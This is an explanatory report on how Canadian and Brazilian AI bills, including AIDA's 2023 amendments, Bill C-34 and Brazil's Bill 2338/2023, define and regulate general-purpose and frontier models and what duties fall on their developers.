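# How AI bills in Canada, Brazil and other Latin American countries treat general-purpose and frontier models

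## Models, uses and the bills in question

Since 2022, governments and legislators in Canada, Brazil and several Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America have drafted bills on artificial intelligence. Most of these bills regulate what people use AI for, such as hiring, lending or medical care. The best-known AI systems, however, are general-purpose. A single system can write software, draft a contract or rank job applicants, and its makers did not plan for everything it can do. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Legislators therefore have to decide whether a law should cover only the employer who uses the software, extend to the firm that sold it, or also include the company, usually a foreign one, that trained the underlying model.

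As of early December 2026, neither Canada nor Brazil has a general AI law. Canada's first bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's has passed one house of Congress and stalled in the other. Peru and El Salvador have AI statutes, both written largely to promote the technology.

### From a model to a hiring decision

To train a language model, a company (the developer) feeds a neural network a very large amount of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The developer decides what data and how much computing power to use, which tests to run and how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them (open weights). Once the weights are published, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

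A second firm, which sells software to personnel departments, turns the model into a system for screening job applicants. The firm trains the model further on old applications, writes standing instructions, connects it to a store of résumés and adds a page where a recruiter sees a score. It controls what goes into the model and what happens to the answers, but it can do little about what the model learned during its original training.

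The system becomes a service once people can reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets one program call another. Whoever runs a service holds the accounts and logs and can cut off a customer. There may well be two services here: recruiters log in to the personnel firm's website, which calls the developer's programming interface each time a résumé arrives. The developer then keeps some control for as long as the firm uses the model, because it can change the model or close the firm's account. If the firm had downloaded open weights instead, the developer would have no such control and might not know that the firm existed.

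In the last stage, an employer (the deployer) uses the system to rank four hundred applicants, sets a cut-off score and decides whether a person will read the applications below it. If the ranking disfavours women, the cause may be the developer's training data, the personnel firm's old applications, the employer's cut-off, or some combination of these that is hard to untangle afterwards.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) uses a similar chain of three actors to explain the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government tabled in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. In the example, a university researcher publishes a model. Firm A trains the model on its own data, turns it into a "high-impact" system (AIDA's name for the systems that would carry the stricter duties) and puts it on the market. Firm B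 runs the system in its own business. The researcher has no obligations under the Act. Firm A must meet the requirements for developing a system and for making it available, which might include testing, safeguards and documentation for buyers. Firm B must check that its use fits the limits that Firm A documented, monitor the system and publish a description of it. If the system causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it failed to meet its own duties.

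The government gave two reasons why the researcher would not be covered: publishing the model was not a commercial activity, and a model alone is not a complete AI system. The first reason clearly does not apply to a frontier developer that sells access to its model. It is less clear whether the second does. On the government's reading, distributing a model as open-source software would not have counted as making a system available for use, but offering a fully functional system through a programming interface would have. Yet the same document lists developing or modifying the models "used in the system" among the regulated activities. A company whose model ended up in someone else's hiring software could therefore have argued either that it was covered or that it was not.

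The Government of Canada recognized the difficulty. In one sentence of an explanatory paper, it wrote that developers of general-purpose systems would need to document and address risks of bias and harmful content, because end users have little influence over how those systems work. The bill as tabled had no category for such systems. In November 2023, the government sent a Commons committee amendments that dealt with them directly.

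### Duties on the use and duties on the model

AIDA as tabled would have imposed use-based duties, which are legal duties that arise from what a system is used for. Regulations would have set the criteria for high-impact systems, and the government named systems that screen people for jobs or credit as early candidates. It planned to weigh factors including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use and whether people could realistically opt out. Once a hiring system counted as high-impact, the firms responsible for it would have had to identify and reduce the risk of harm or biased output before release, and to notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. A firm that used the same model to sort holiday photographs would presumably have had none of these duties.

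A model-level duty applies because of the model itself, regardless of how anyone later uses it. It usually takes effect once training has used more than a stated number of operations, called a compute threshold. European Union law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

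Duties on uses and duties on models each leave gaps. The same score can be harmless when a recruiter uses it to decide which résumé to read first, and unlawful when software uses it to reject people automatically. Only a rule about the use can distinguish these cases, and only the employer is in a position to comply with it. But use-based duties, such as filing an impact assessment, don't cover someone who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network, because that person is not a deployer in any listed sector. To address the model's ability to help beforehand, the law has to regulate the developer or whoever runs the chatbot. Model-level duties, however, also burden models that would never have hurt anyone, and they use the amount of computation as a proxy, which becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

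Use-based duties can, to some extent, affect model suppliers indirectly. A personnel-software firm that must document its system's limitations will ask its supplier what the model was trained on and how it performed in tests. But nothing in the Canadian example obliges the supplier to answer, and a small firm in Winnipeg has little bargaining power over a large one in San Francisco.

Some provisions fit neither description. AIDA would have made it a crime to make an AI system available if the person knew it was likely to cause serious harm, or was reckless about that risk, and its use then caused such harm. The offence was not limited to the listed high-impact uses, so in principle it covered makers of general-purpose systems. But because it required actual harm and proof beyond reasonable doubt, it would have been a weak tool for prevention.

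Canada's current bill, C-34, imposes duties based on the service a company provides. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), the companies behind AI chatbots would have a duty to act "responsibly", with measures to make harmful content less likely and protocols for users in crisis. Such a law applies to companies that run widely used chatbots, regardless of how they trained the models. Most frontier developers run chatbots, so the bill could bind several of them as operators.

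### Where the developers are

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading closed models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open-weight ones. Cohere, founded in Toronto, trains its own language models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments, but it is some way behind the leaders in capability. Canada does have plenty of AI research and smaller firms. In its companion document to AIDA, the Government of Canada counted 20 public AI research labs and more than 850 AI start-ups, and put federal funding under the national AI strategy at 568 million Canadian dollars.

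Brazil's best-known language-model effort is probably Maritaca AI's Sabiá series, which began with further training of existing foreign models on Portuguese text. That puts Maritaca's early work somewhere between the developer and Firm A in the chain above. A test programme at the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, gives some indication of what other Brazilian firms do. The authority chose three companies through a public call to try out products under its supervision from March 2026, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). One works on the security of AI agents, one on railway management, and one on a medical tool that uses customised language models. All three are building systems for particular jobs, though they are a small sample.

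A duty on frontier models would therefore fall almost entirely on foreign companies, while a duty on how AI is used would fall largely on domestic employers, banks, hospitals and software firms.

### The bills and where they stand

| Country | Bill or law | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27 | Tabled June 2022; died January 2025 |
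| Canada | Bill C-34, Safe Social Media Act | Introduced 10 June 2026; in committee in the House of Commons on 5 December 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, the general AI bill | Senate passed it 10 December 2024; stalled in the Chamber of Deputies on 23 November 2026 |
| Chile | Government bill on AI systems | Introduced May 2024; Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2025 and sent it to the Senate |
| Colombia | Government bill on AI | Filed in the Senate July 2025 |
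| Mexico | Many separate proposals | No general AI law at the end of 2025 |
| Argentina | Several competing bills | None enacted at the end of 2025 |
| Peru | Law 31814 | Enacted July 2023; implementing regulation issued September 2025 |
| El Salvador | Law to promote AI and related technologies | Legislative Assembly passed it in February 2025 |

The Chilean, Colombian, Mexican and Argentine entries date from 2025, and matters there may have moved since.

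Bill C-34 is moving fastest. Its sponsor is Marc Miller, the culture minister. It would enact two statutes, a Digital Safety Act and another setting up a Digital Safety Commission, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, as the law professor Michael Geist reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the minister can largely decide which amendments survive. Geist quotes an opposition member who told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the Commission and issuing its first rules would probably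 take 12 to 18 months or more after passage.

The president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and the AI bill's rapporteur, the deputy who writes the committee's opinion on it, agreed to hold a plenary vote on 27 May 2026, but the vote did not take place that day. TozziniFreire attributes this to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. The government sent Congress a complementary bill in December 2025 that would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation, and by 1 October 2026 the main bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

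On 23 November, the columnist Matheus Leitão wrote in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026) that the AI bill was still stalled, and that a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms had managed to delay both it and a competition bill aimed at technology giants. Days later, the Chamber passed a technology bill separate from the AI bill. It concerns special antitrust rules for companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and now goes to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

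Brazil has some rules on AI even though its bill has stalled. The Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution, due to take effect on 26 August 2026, that leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions with the physician and forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient. TozziniFreire also lists binding principles for telecommunications operators that use AI. These duties are purely use-based, so a hospital must comply whichever model its software runs on, and a company that only trained the model has no duties under them.

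Anyone reading one of these bills to find out whether it binds that company has to ask, roughly in this order:

1. Which models does the text cover, and does a model count before somebody has built a system on it?
2. What must the developer do before release and afterwards, and does it owe anything for the material it trained on?
3. Which version of the text is under discussion, and which of its provisions are still in dispute?
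4. If the duties fall on whoever runs a service or puts a system to use, does any of them still reach the developer?
5. How would a regulator enforce the duty against a company with no staff or assets in the country?
6. Do the duties extend to catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale that no listed use would bring to a regulator's attention?
7. Why did the drafters put the duties where they did?

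## Which models each bill covers

Canada and Brazil began with bills that had little or nothing on general-purpose AI, and drafters added definitions later. The Canadian definition is based on what the developer designed a system for, and the Brazilian one on what the system can do. Bill C-34 covers only conversational chatbots, whatever model they use, and has no general-purpose category.

### Canada: what the developer designed

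AIDA, as tabled in 2022, defined an AI system as technology that uses machine learning or another technique to process data related to human activities in order to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. That definition easily covers software running a large language model, but the stricter duties applied only to high-impact systems. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), written for the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, compares this version line by line with the November 2023 amendments. The terms "general-purpose system" and "machine learning model" appear only in the text the amendments added.

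The amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the federal industry department, define a general-purpose system as an AI system designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, or designed so that others could adapt it to them, including purposes "not contemplated during the system's development". To apply the definition, one would look at how the company described its product, what the licence allows and whether the company sells tools for adapting the product to other jobs. The definition does not depend on how capable a system is, so it excludes even a strong chess engine and includes a clumsy all-purpose assistant. The wording on adaptation also covers products that developers sell to other firms to build on and that ordinary users never see.

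The amendments define a machine learning model separately, as a "digital representation of patterns identified in data" that an algorithm produces so that software can recognise or replicate those patterns. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models, but the duties on models would have applied only when someone made a model available "for incorporation into a high-impact system". A developer would therefore have had duties if it supplied its model to makers of hiring software, but not if it supplied the same model to a video-game studio.

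A system is high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses falls into a listed class. There are seven:

- employment decisions
- access to services and their price
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

Another clause confirms that a system can be both general-purpose and high-impact. The government expected that providers of general-purpose systems would often take measures to prevent high-impact uses, and that a provider who intended such a use would have to meet both sets of requirements.

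This gives the developer considerable influence over its own classification. A usage policy that forbids hiring decisions is some evidence that hiring is not an intended use, though weaker evidence if the company knew that half its customers were recruiters. Under the amendments, an AI and Data Commissioner could order a company to hand over its own assessment of whether its system was general-purpose or high-impact, or whether its model was meant for a high-impact system. The Commissioner then had to tell the company in writing whether the Commissioner agreed, and why. For a system that was neither general-purpose nor high-impact, the main duty was to tell people that they were communicating with an AI system if they might otherwise think it was a person.

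### Brazil: what the system can do

Brazil's bill, as Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, addressed general-purpose systems in a single clause. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an English copy in a database of AI laws, defines an AI system, a provider and an operator, but not general-purpose or generative AI. Every provider had to classify its system's risk before putting it on the market. Article 13, paragraph 1, added that providers of general-purpose systems had to include the intended purposes in that assessment, with reference to the bill's list of high-risk uses. A provider that listed only harmless purposes would therefore have had a low-risk system, at least until the regulator reclassified it.

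The Senate replaced this approach in 2024. Senator Eduardo Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, a December 2024 report to the Senate's temporary committee on AI, contained a text with thirty definitions. The committee approved that text on 5 December. The full Senate passed a substitute text on 10 December and attached a revised version on 19 December, according to the Senado Federal's tracking page.

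The committee's version defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. The system must be "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks and serving different purposes", including purposes for which it was not specifically developed or trained. Other firms may also be able to integrate it into their own systems. The quoted English is from *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil.

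A system can be general-purpose under one bill but not the other, because the Canadian definition depends on the purposes a system is designed for and the Brazilian definition on those it is capable of serving. Suppose a small firm in Recife downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on Brazilian court rulings and sells it as a drafting aid for lawyers. The product is probably not general-purpose under the Canadian definition, because the firm designed it for one field. It probably is under the Brazilian definition, because the model can still write poems and correct computer code. An assistant designed for every purpose but good at hardly any would probably meet the Canadian definition but not the Brazilian one.

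A separate definition of generative AI covers any model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Most chatbots meet both definitions. A model that only draws pictures is generative but hardly general-purpose, while a large model that sorts many kinds of documents but writes nothing might meet only the general-purpose definition.

The bill defines general-purpose AI as a system and generative AI as a model, but it never defines "model". It defines a developer as someone who develops a system in order to put it on the market or use it in a service of their own. A company that only trains models could therefore try to argue that it is not a developer. The argument looks weak, because the bill also exempts research on "models" before release, and that exemption would be largely unnecessary if the bill did not cover models.

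A system that meets either definition is subject to the bill's main duties on general-purpose and generative AI only if it poses systemic risk, which the bill defines by the system's possible effects on fundamental rights. Several senators proposed limiting the duties to high-risk systems instead. Gomes rejected their amendments, arguing that the text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk.

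### Bill C-34: what a chatbot service is

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a "chatbot service" as an AI system with five features, all of which must be present:

1. It communicates over the internet.
2. People can reach it on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada.
3. It uses a natural-language interface to give adaptive, human-like responses in a conversational format.
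4. Someone could use it, over multiple interactions or sessions, to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship, an intimate relationship or therapeutic support.
5. Neither its developer nor its operator has fully determined its responses in advance.

The fourth feature concerns what a system is "capable of being used" for, so it is not limited to companion apps. A general assistant marketed for office work also has this feature, because it will generally play the part of a friend if a user asks it to. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the pseudonymous writer arcanistzed expects the definition to cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI. The writer objects that it does not clearly cover a plush toy or a learning robot that a child talks to directly, although such a device can encourage the same attachment. The writer proposes a category for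 public AI systems that applies regardless of how people reach them.

Most of the duties apply only to a "regulated" chatbot service. A service becomes regulated when its number of users reaches a threshold that the government will set by regulation, which may differ by type of service. The government can also designate a smaller service if it concludes that the service poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Operators below the threshold must still give the new Digital Safety Commission information about their user numbers when it asks.

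### No text sets a compute threshold

Unlike EU law, the two Canadian texts and Brazil's bill do not pick out models by the amount of computation used to train them, and none of the three sets a minimum score on a capability test. The only numerical threshold any of them provides for is the user count in Bill C-34, which measures popularity. A companion app running on a small model would therefore be a regulated service if enough Canadians used it, while a far more capable chatbot with few users would be regulated only if the government designated it.

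Under the 2023 amendments, a two-person company offering a small all-purpose assistant for mobile phones would have been in the same legal category as a frontier developer, though regulations could have treated them differently. The amendments allowed rules to "distinguish among different categories" of systems, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected to set different requirements for distinct types of general-purpose system. The Commissioner would also have had to consider a business's size when enforcing the Act. The government could probably have added a compute threshold later by regulation, without returning to Parliament, but AIDA died before any regulations were made.

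The reference to "large-scale" training data in Brazil's bill comes closest to a measure of size. But it excludes very little, because the bill gives no figure and developers now train even small language models on enormous quantities of text. The systemic-risk condition is more likely to exclude small models, since a product with a few hundred users will seldom have a significant effect on the rights of a whole society. The regulator would have to judge this case by case or write rules for it.

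Because the definitions set no compute threshold, they avoid the weakness of using computation as a proxy for capability. But none of the texts has a category containing only the most capable models, so a legislator who wanted a rule to apply only to those models would first need to add a new definition.

### When coverage begins

Canada's 2022 bill regulated "designing, developing or making available" an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade, so a company could have had obligations while it was still building the system. The government's 2023 amendments replaced this with a new section 5.1, which limited the main part of the Act to systems and models made available in the course of such trade, and to the operation of systems used in the course of it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained that companies should take the key steps throughout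 a system's life but would not have to demonstrate compliance before it went on the market, for example during research and development. The department presented this as alignment with the EU's AI Act.

Under the amendments, a general-purpose system would have counted as a distinct system if a company changed it in a way that could make its use bring different risks or make existing safeguards less effective. The steps required before a first release would then have applied to the changed system. Developers update their chatbots often, so this rule could have been a considerable burden or safeguard, depending on how strictly the Commissioner read "could". Systems already on the market when the Act took effect would have had until a date set by regulation to comply.

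Brazil's bill begins to apply at nearly the same point, because it exempts research, testing and development of systems, applications or models before anyone puts them on the market or into service. Consumer, data-protection, environmental and copyright law still apply to that work, and tests in real conditions must comply with the AI bill. "Placing on the market" means first making a system available to users, whether for payment or free of charge. The Canadian amendments have a trade and commerce requirement but do not mention free release. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other products is presumably engaged in commerce, but a university that gives one away may not be.

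In Brazil too, a company's role can change when it puts a system to a new purpose. Three amendments would have changed the role only if the company substantially altered the system. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

Bill C-34 does not cover a chatbot before its release, because only a publicly accessible service counts as a chatbot service. After the government brings the Act into force by order, the operator's main duties apply once the service passes the user threshold or the government designates it.

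### Exemptions for open source, defence and private use

Brazil's bill does not fully exempt open-source AI. It instructs regulators to create simplified regimes, with lighter obligations, for "open and free standards and formats" unless they are high-risk, and for innovation projects and projects of public interest. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to exempt open formats from the law entirely, along with AI built specifically for scientific research. Gomes refused, saying only that the research exemption was already broad. The phrase "standards and formats" may not cover model weights. Regulators might also hesitate to extend the simplified regimes to a large foreign company, because their stated aim is to promote national technological development. The 2023 Canadian amendments contain no provision on open source.

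Canada's AIDA excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or of the heads of two intelligence agencies, but Brazil's bill excludes only systems developed and used "solely and exclusively" for national defence. The Brazilian bill would therefore still cover a commercial language model that the army uses, because its developer also made it for other customers. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) quotes the current wording, which matches the committee's apart from the numbering, and argues that even this exemption leaves too much unregulated. The group proposes adding a reference to due process and individual rights, modelled on Brazil's data protection law.

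AIDA also did not apply to federal government institutions, but it did apply to companies selling them systems. Brazil's bill exempts individuals who use AI only for personal, non-economic purposes, and services that only store or transport data for AI systems. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a slide presentation on the text the Senate passed, also lists an exclusion for online content moderation, which Canada's amendments had included among the seven high-impact classes.

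Bill C-34 lets the government exclude AI systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose named in regulations. An airline's booking assistant might qualify one day, but a general-purpose chatbot could not because it serves many purposes.

### Four cases

The table gives the most likely reading for the company that trained the model.

| Case | Canada's 2023 amendments | Brazil's Senate-passed bill | Bill C-34 |
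|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold only through a programming interface | Inside, as a general-purpose system | Inside | Probably outside, though a customer's chatbot may be inside |
| Open-weight model | Uncertain | Probably inside, perhaps with lighter duties | Outside, though a public chatbot running the model may be inside |
| Public chatbot | Inside | Inside | Inside once it has enough users or the government designates it |
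| Model used only within the company that built it | Outside during research; arguable for commercial use | Outside during research; probably inside once in regular use | Outside |

When a developer sells access to a model through a programming interface, customers use the model together with software that runs it, filters requests and returns answers. The developer designed this combination for others to adapt, so it is a general-purpose system under the Canadian amendments. If one of the customers is the personnel-software firm from the earlier example, the rule on models for high-impact systems may also apply, depending on whether the developer supplied the model with that use in mind. The Brazilian definition fits almost word for word, since it refers to integration into other systems.

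Bill C-34 is harder to apply. The public does not chat through a bare API, so the "chatbot service" is the website or app that a developer's customer builds on it, and that customer is the operator. It would be a stretch to argue that the developer is also an operator because its servers compose every reply, although the bill defines an operator as a person who operates a service "through any means". As arcanistzed points out, a small operator can change its chatbot's interface, standing instructions and filters, but usually not the model.

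A file of open weights is clearly a machine learning model under Canada's proposed amendments. It is doubtful whether the file is also a general-purpose *system*, because the amendments define an AI system as something that makes inferences using a model, and a file alone makes none. The case for calling it a system is stronger if the developer also publishes software to run the model. Otherwise, the developer might have duties only if it offered the model for use in high-impact systems, and whoever later ran the model would have to meet any requirements the developer had not. Brazil's text avoids most of this difficulty because it defines generative AI as a model and counts free distribution as placing on the market. It exempts a person who runs the weights at home for fun, but the exemption does not cover the company that released them.

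All three texts cover a company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot, though Bill C-34 applies only once the chatbot has enough users. Under the Canadian amendments, the company both makes the system available and manages its operations, so it would have had the duties of both roles. Its chatbot might also have counted as a high-impact system, even if the company hadn't intended that. The government's guide to the health-care class mentions systems "that provide health advice directly to Canadians over the Internet", and people often ask general chatbots about their symptoms. The company could have argued that this was not an intended use, but that would have been difficult if it advertised the chatbot's medical knowledge.

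Bill C-34 does not apply to a model used only inside the company, because the public has no access to it. The other two texts exclude a model that is still in the laboratory. They are less clear about an unreleased model that the company uses in its business, for instance to write code for products it sells abroad. The Canadian amendments covered the running of systems "used in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and a Commissioner could have argued that this included such a use, even though the company had not released the model. The company's best answer would have been the government's statement that research and development were not covered.

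In Brazil the exemption ends when a company puts a model "into service", which the committee's text does not define. The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for their own benefit, which suggests that regular internal use counts as putting a model into service. A frontier developer that used an unreleased model only to help design the next one could still claim that the whole activity was research, and the definitions do not clearly rule this out.

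## What Canada's 2023 amendments would have required of developers

AIDA, as tabled in 2022, would have let a company release a general-purpose system in Canada without any outside check beforehand. A member of the Commons industry committee said in a question to witnesses, reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the bill required no conformity assessment before release, though the minister could order an audit. The November 2023 amendments would have added duties that began before a system's first release and continued for as long as it ran.

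None of these duties took effect, because Bill C-27 lapsed when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, *INDU Committee Meeting*). The committee had begun its clause-by-clause review in April 2024, according to a Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024). Many witnesses had testified before they could read the amendments. In a December 2023 letter published by the civil liberties association BCCLA (2023), civil society groups called the amended bill "effectively a fundamentally new piece of legislation" and pointed out that those witnesses could not return unless the committee restarted its hearings.

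### Before the first release

Section 7 would have applied to whoever first made a general-purpose system available in international or interprovincial trade. Before launching an all-purpose assistant, a company would have had to put measures in place for the data used in development and assess the adverse impacts of any "reasonably foreseeable" use, intended or not. Even if its usage policy forbade medical advice, the company would still have had to assess that use, because people would foreseeably ask for it anyway.

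The company would then have had to take measures to assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from those uses, and to test whether the mitigation worked. (Biased output is, roughly, output that discriminates on a ground prohibited by Canada's human rights law.) For an assistant, the measures might have included training the model to refuse some requests and filtering its answers. Staff might have tested these measures by trying to get around them.

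The text set no passing standard for these tests. It did not say how much risk could remain, and it did not expressly forbid a release after poor results. A regulator could have argued that a safeguard that fails its test does not mitigate anything, so the company had not met the earlier duty, but a company eager to release would probably have disagreed.

The system would also have needed any human-oversight features the regulations prescribed, and the company would have had to write a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks. The company would have had to keep records showing that it had met most of these requirements and documenting the data and processes it used to develop the system.

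Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said in its guide to the amendments that general-purpose systems pose distinct and broad risks, some of them society-wide, especially when the public can use the systems directly. AI Governance & Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) supported separate rules for general-purpose systems and called sections 7 and 8 "proportionate and robust". But the group objected that the duties started too late, because some dangers arise during research.

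### Detectable output

If a general-purpose system generated text, images, audio or video, its developer would have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that members of the public could identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. One method is watermarking. A language model can, for instance, favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect. The developer would also have had to take any measures that the regulations prescribed.

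The department was worried that people could make convincing synthetic media for almost nothing, and that this could worsen disinformation and harm democratic institutions. It chose the "best efforts" standard because watermarking was still developing, and it planned to update the regulations as the techniques improved.

Cohere, a Toronto model developer, objected in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) that a customer could remove a watermark while deploying a model, without the developer knowing or being able to intervene. It wanted the deployer to have the duty instead, and thought it commercially unreasonable to make developers supply free detection software. Cohere was right that watermarks are fragile, but the best-efforts standard partly allowed for this, since a developer could meet it even if a customer later removed the mark. The objection about software is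 harder to answer. The text didn't require developers to provide the software themselves, but readers can seldom recognise fluent AI text unaided, so somebody would have had to build and maintain a detector.

Sookman, citing the legal scholar Martin Ebers, added that watermarks had problems with accuracy, robustness and standardisation. He also noted that the amendments did not address the use of people's names, likenesses or voices in fake recordings. The drafting unnecessarily widened that gap, because the section 7 duty to make output detectable applied only to general-purpose systems. An app built solely to clone voices would probably not have been one, so its maker would not have had that duty.

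### The third-party assessment

The last condition of release was that a qualified third party assess whether the company had met all the others. The assessor would have been checking compliance with section 7, so it might have confirmed that the company had tested its safeguards without repeating the tests itself. Section 7 did not require the company to send the result to the AI and Data Commissioner or wait for approval, so it was not a licensing scheme, although regulations could perhaps have added one.

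The requirement for an outside assessment covered every general-purpose system, however small, but section 10's list of requirements for high-impact systems did not include it. A start-up with an all-purpose writing assistant would have had to pay for an assessment, while a company selling software to the police would not, unless that software was also general-purpose. However, section 10 required high-impact systems to perform reliably even in adverse or unusual circumstances, which section 7 did not require of general-purpose systems.

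Cohere argued that assessments of complex models were expensive and that few people had the skills to do them. It proposed limiting them to general-purpose systems that posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and pointed out that EU law requires third-party assessments only in limited cases, such as some biometric identification systems. The department's guide gives no specific reason for the third-party assessment and omits it from its summary of the main requirements for general-purpose systems.

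Checks before release had some support in the committee. On 5 December 2023, the law professor Céline Castets-Renard said it was essential to have a compliance and verification system before products reach the market (openparliament.ca, 2023). The professor also considered it economically necessary for Canadian firms because other countries would have one. That is a reasonable argument for checking before release, but it does not explain why even the smallest general-purpose system would have needed an outside assessor when police software would not.

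### At release and after a change

Under section 8, anyone who made a general-purpose system available would have had to give the plain-language description to its users, or publish it on a website if the system was open to the public. This duty would have covered every company that made the system available, including a cloud platform that resold access, and not only the first to release it. The department's guide says that "operators" must publish the description, but the section refers to people who make a system available. The amendments did not define making a system available or managing its operations, and Cohere asked for definitions of both.

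Business groups objected to publishing the risks. The Canadian Bankers Association's *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024) warned that a description could reveal confidential information or weaknesses in critical systems, such as those that detect financial crime. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same argument in nearly the same words. Both would have given the public a general account and left the details for the regulator. (The Chamber's suggested wording for section 7 nevertheless kept the risks in the description, presumably by mistake.)

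The department justified publication by saying that Canadians need this information to use the new tools effectively and appropriately. A warning that an assistant sometimes invents medical facts helps its users and is of little use to a criminal. A bank's description of what its fraud filter misses would be more useful to a criminal, but section 8 had no exception for it.

Under section 8.1, a changed system could count as a new one. The triggers included changes that created different risks, weakened safeguards, made the published description inaccurate, or could stop prescribed measures for identifying AI output from working. A developer that made such a change needed a new third-party assessment before releasing the changed system.

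Cohere complained that the section had no materiality threshold, so inconsequential changes could trigger the whole process. The department's guide describes the rule as one for changes "so substantial" that they alter how a system would meet its obligations, but the section's test is only whether the risks *could* be different. AI Governance & Safety Canada welcomed the rule because relatively small edits can significantly change a system's behaviour. Both points are fair, and they show how hard the threshold is to draft. The rule might also have delayed safety fixes. Retraining a model to remove one weakness can introduce another, and the developer would then have needed a new assessment before releasing the repaired version.

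The bankers also found it unclear who would have to meet the requirements for a modified system. The guide assigns that duty to whoever controls the change. On that reading, a customer that substantially retrained an assistant and put it on the market would have had to meet section 7 itself.

### In operation

Section 8.2 would have applied to whoever managed the operations of a general-purpose system, including a developer that ran its own chatbot. The operator would have had to keep identifying and mitigating risks, test the safeguards and make sure humans oversaw the system. The department reasoned that an assessment before release will miss some risks, because people are "not only expected, but encouraged" to use general-purpose systems in ways nobody anticipated.

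If the operator had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, directly or indirectly, it had to find out whether this was true. It had to do the same if it suspected that its safeguards were not effective against a risk of serious harm. If either suspicion proved correct, it had to:

1. stop the system until it had new or modified safeguards that would mitigate the risk;
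2. send a report to the Commissioner;
3. notify the Commissioner when the system resumed operation.

The operator did not need the Commissioner's permission to resume, and the section itself set no deadline for the investigation or the report. Because the section covered failed safeguards, it could apply before anyone was hurt. The department said the matching rule for high-impact systems covered near misses, where luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm.

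The section required the operator to stop the system only after it had confirmed the problem. The Canadian Bankers Association misread this duty as arising as soon as there were grounds for suspicion. Its main concern was sound, however, because shutting down a system that supports public safety or critical infrastructure can do more harm than leaving it on, and the section made no exception for such systems. The association also found the meaning of "serious harm" unclear. The guide gives death and bodily harm as examples but has no legal force.

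The duty to stop is more awkward to apply to general-purpose systems. If a chatbot with millions of users gave one of them instructions that led to a serious injury, section 8.2, read literally, would have required the operator to shut down the whole system, including for people using it to translate letters, until it had a better safeguard. In practice, the operator might have added a filter within hours and called that a modified measure. The Commissioner would then have had to decide, probably some weeks later, whether the filter mitigated the risk.

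### The accountability framework

Section 12 would have required anyone who made a general-purpose or high-impact system available, or managed its operations, to maintain a written accountability framework. The framework had to set out the roles and reporting lines of everyone who helped release or run the system, the training they had to receive, and the company's policies on risk and data. An operator's framework also had to explain how staff should report serious harm or safeguards that did not work to the company, but it did not have to give them a way to report these to the Commissioner.

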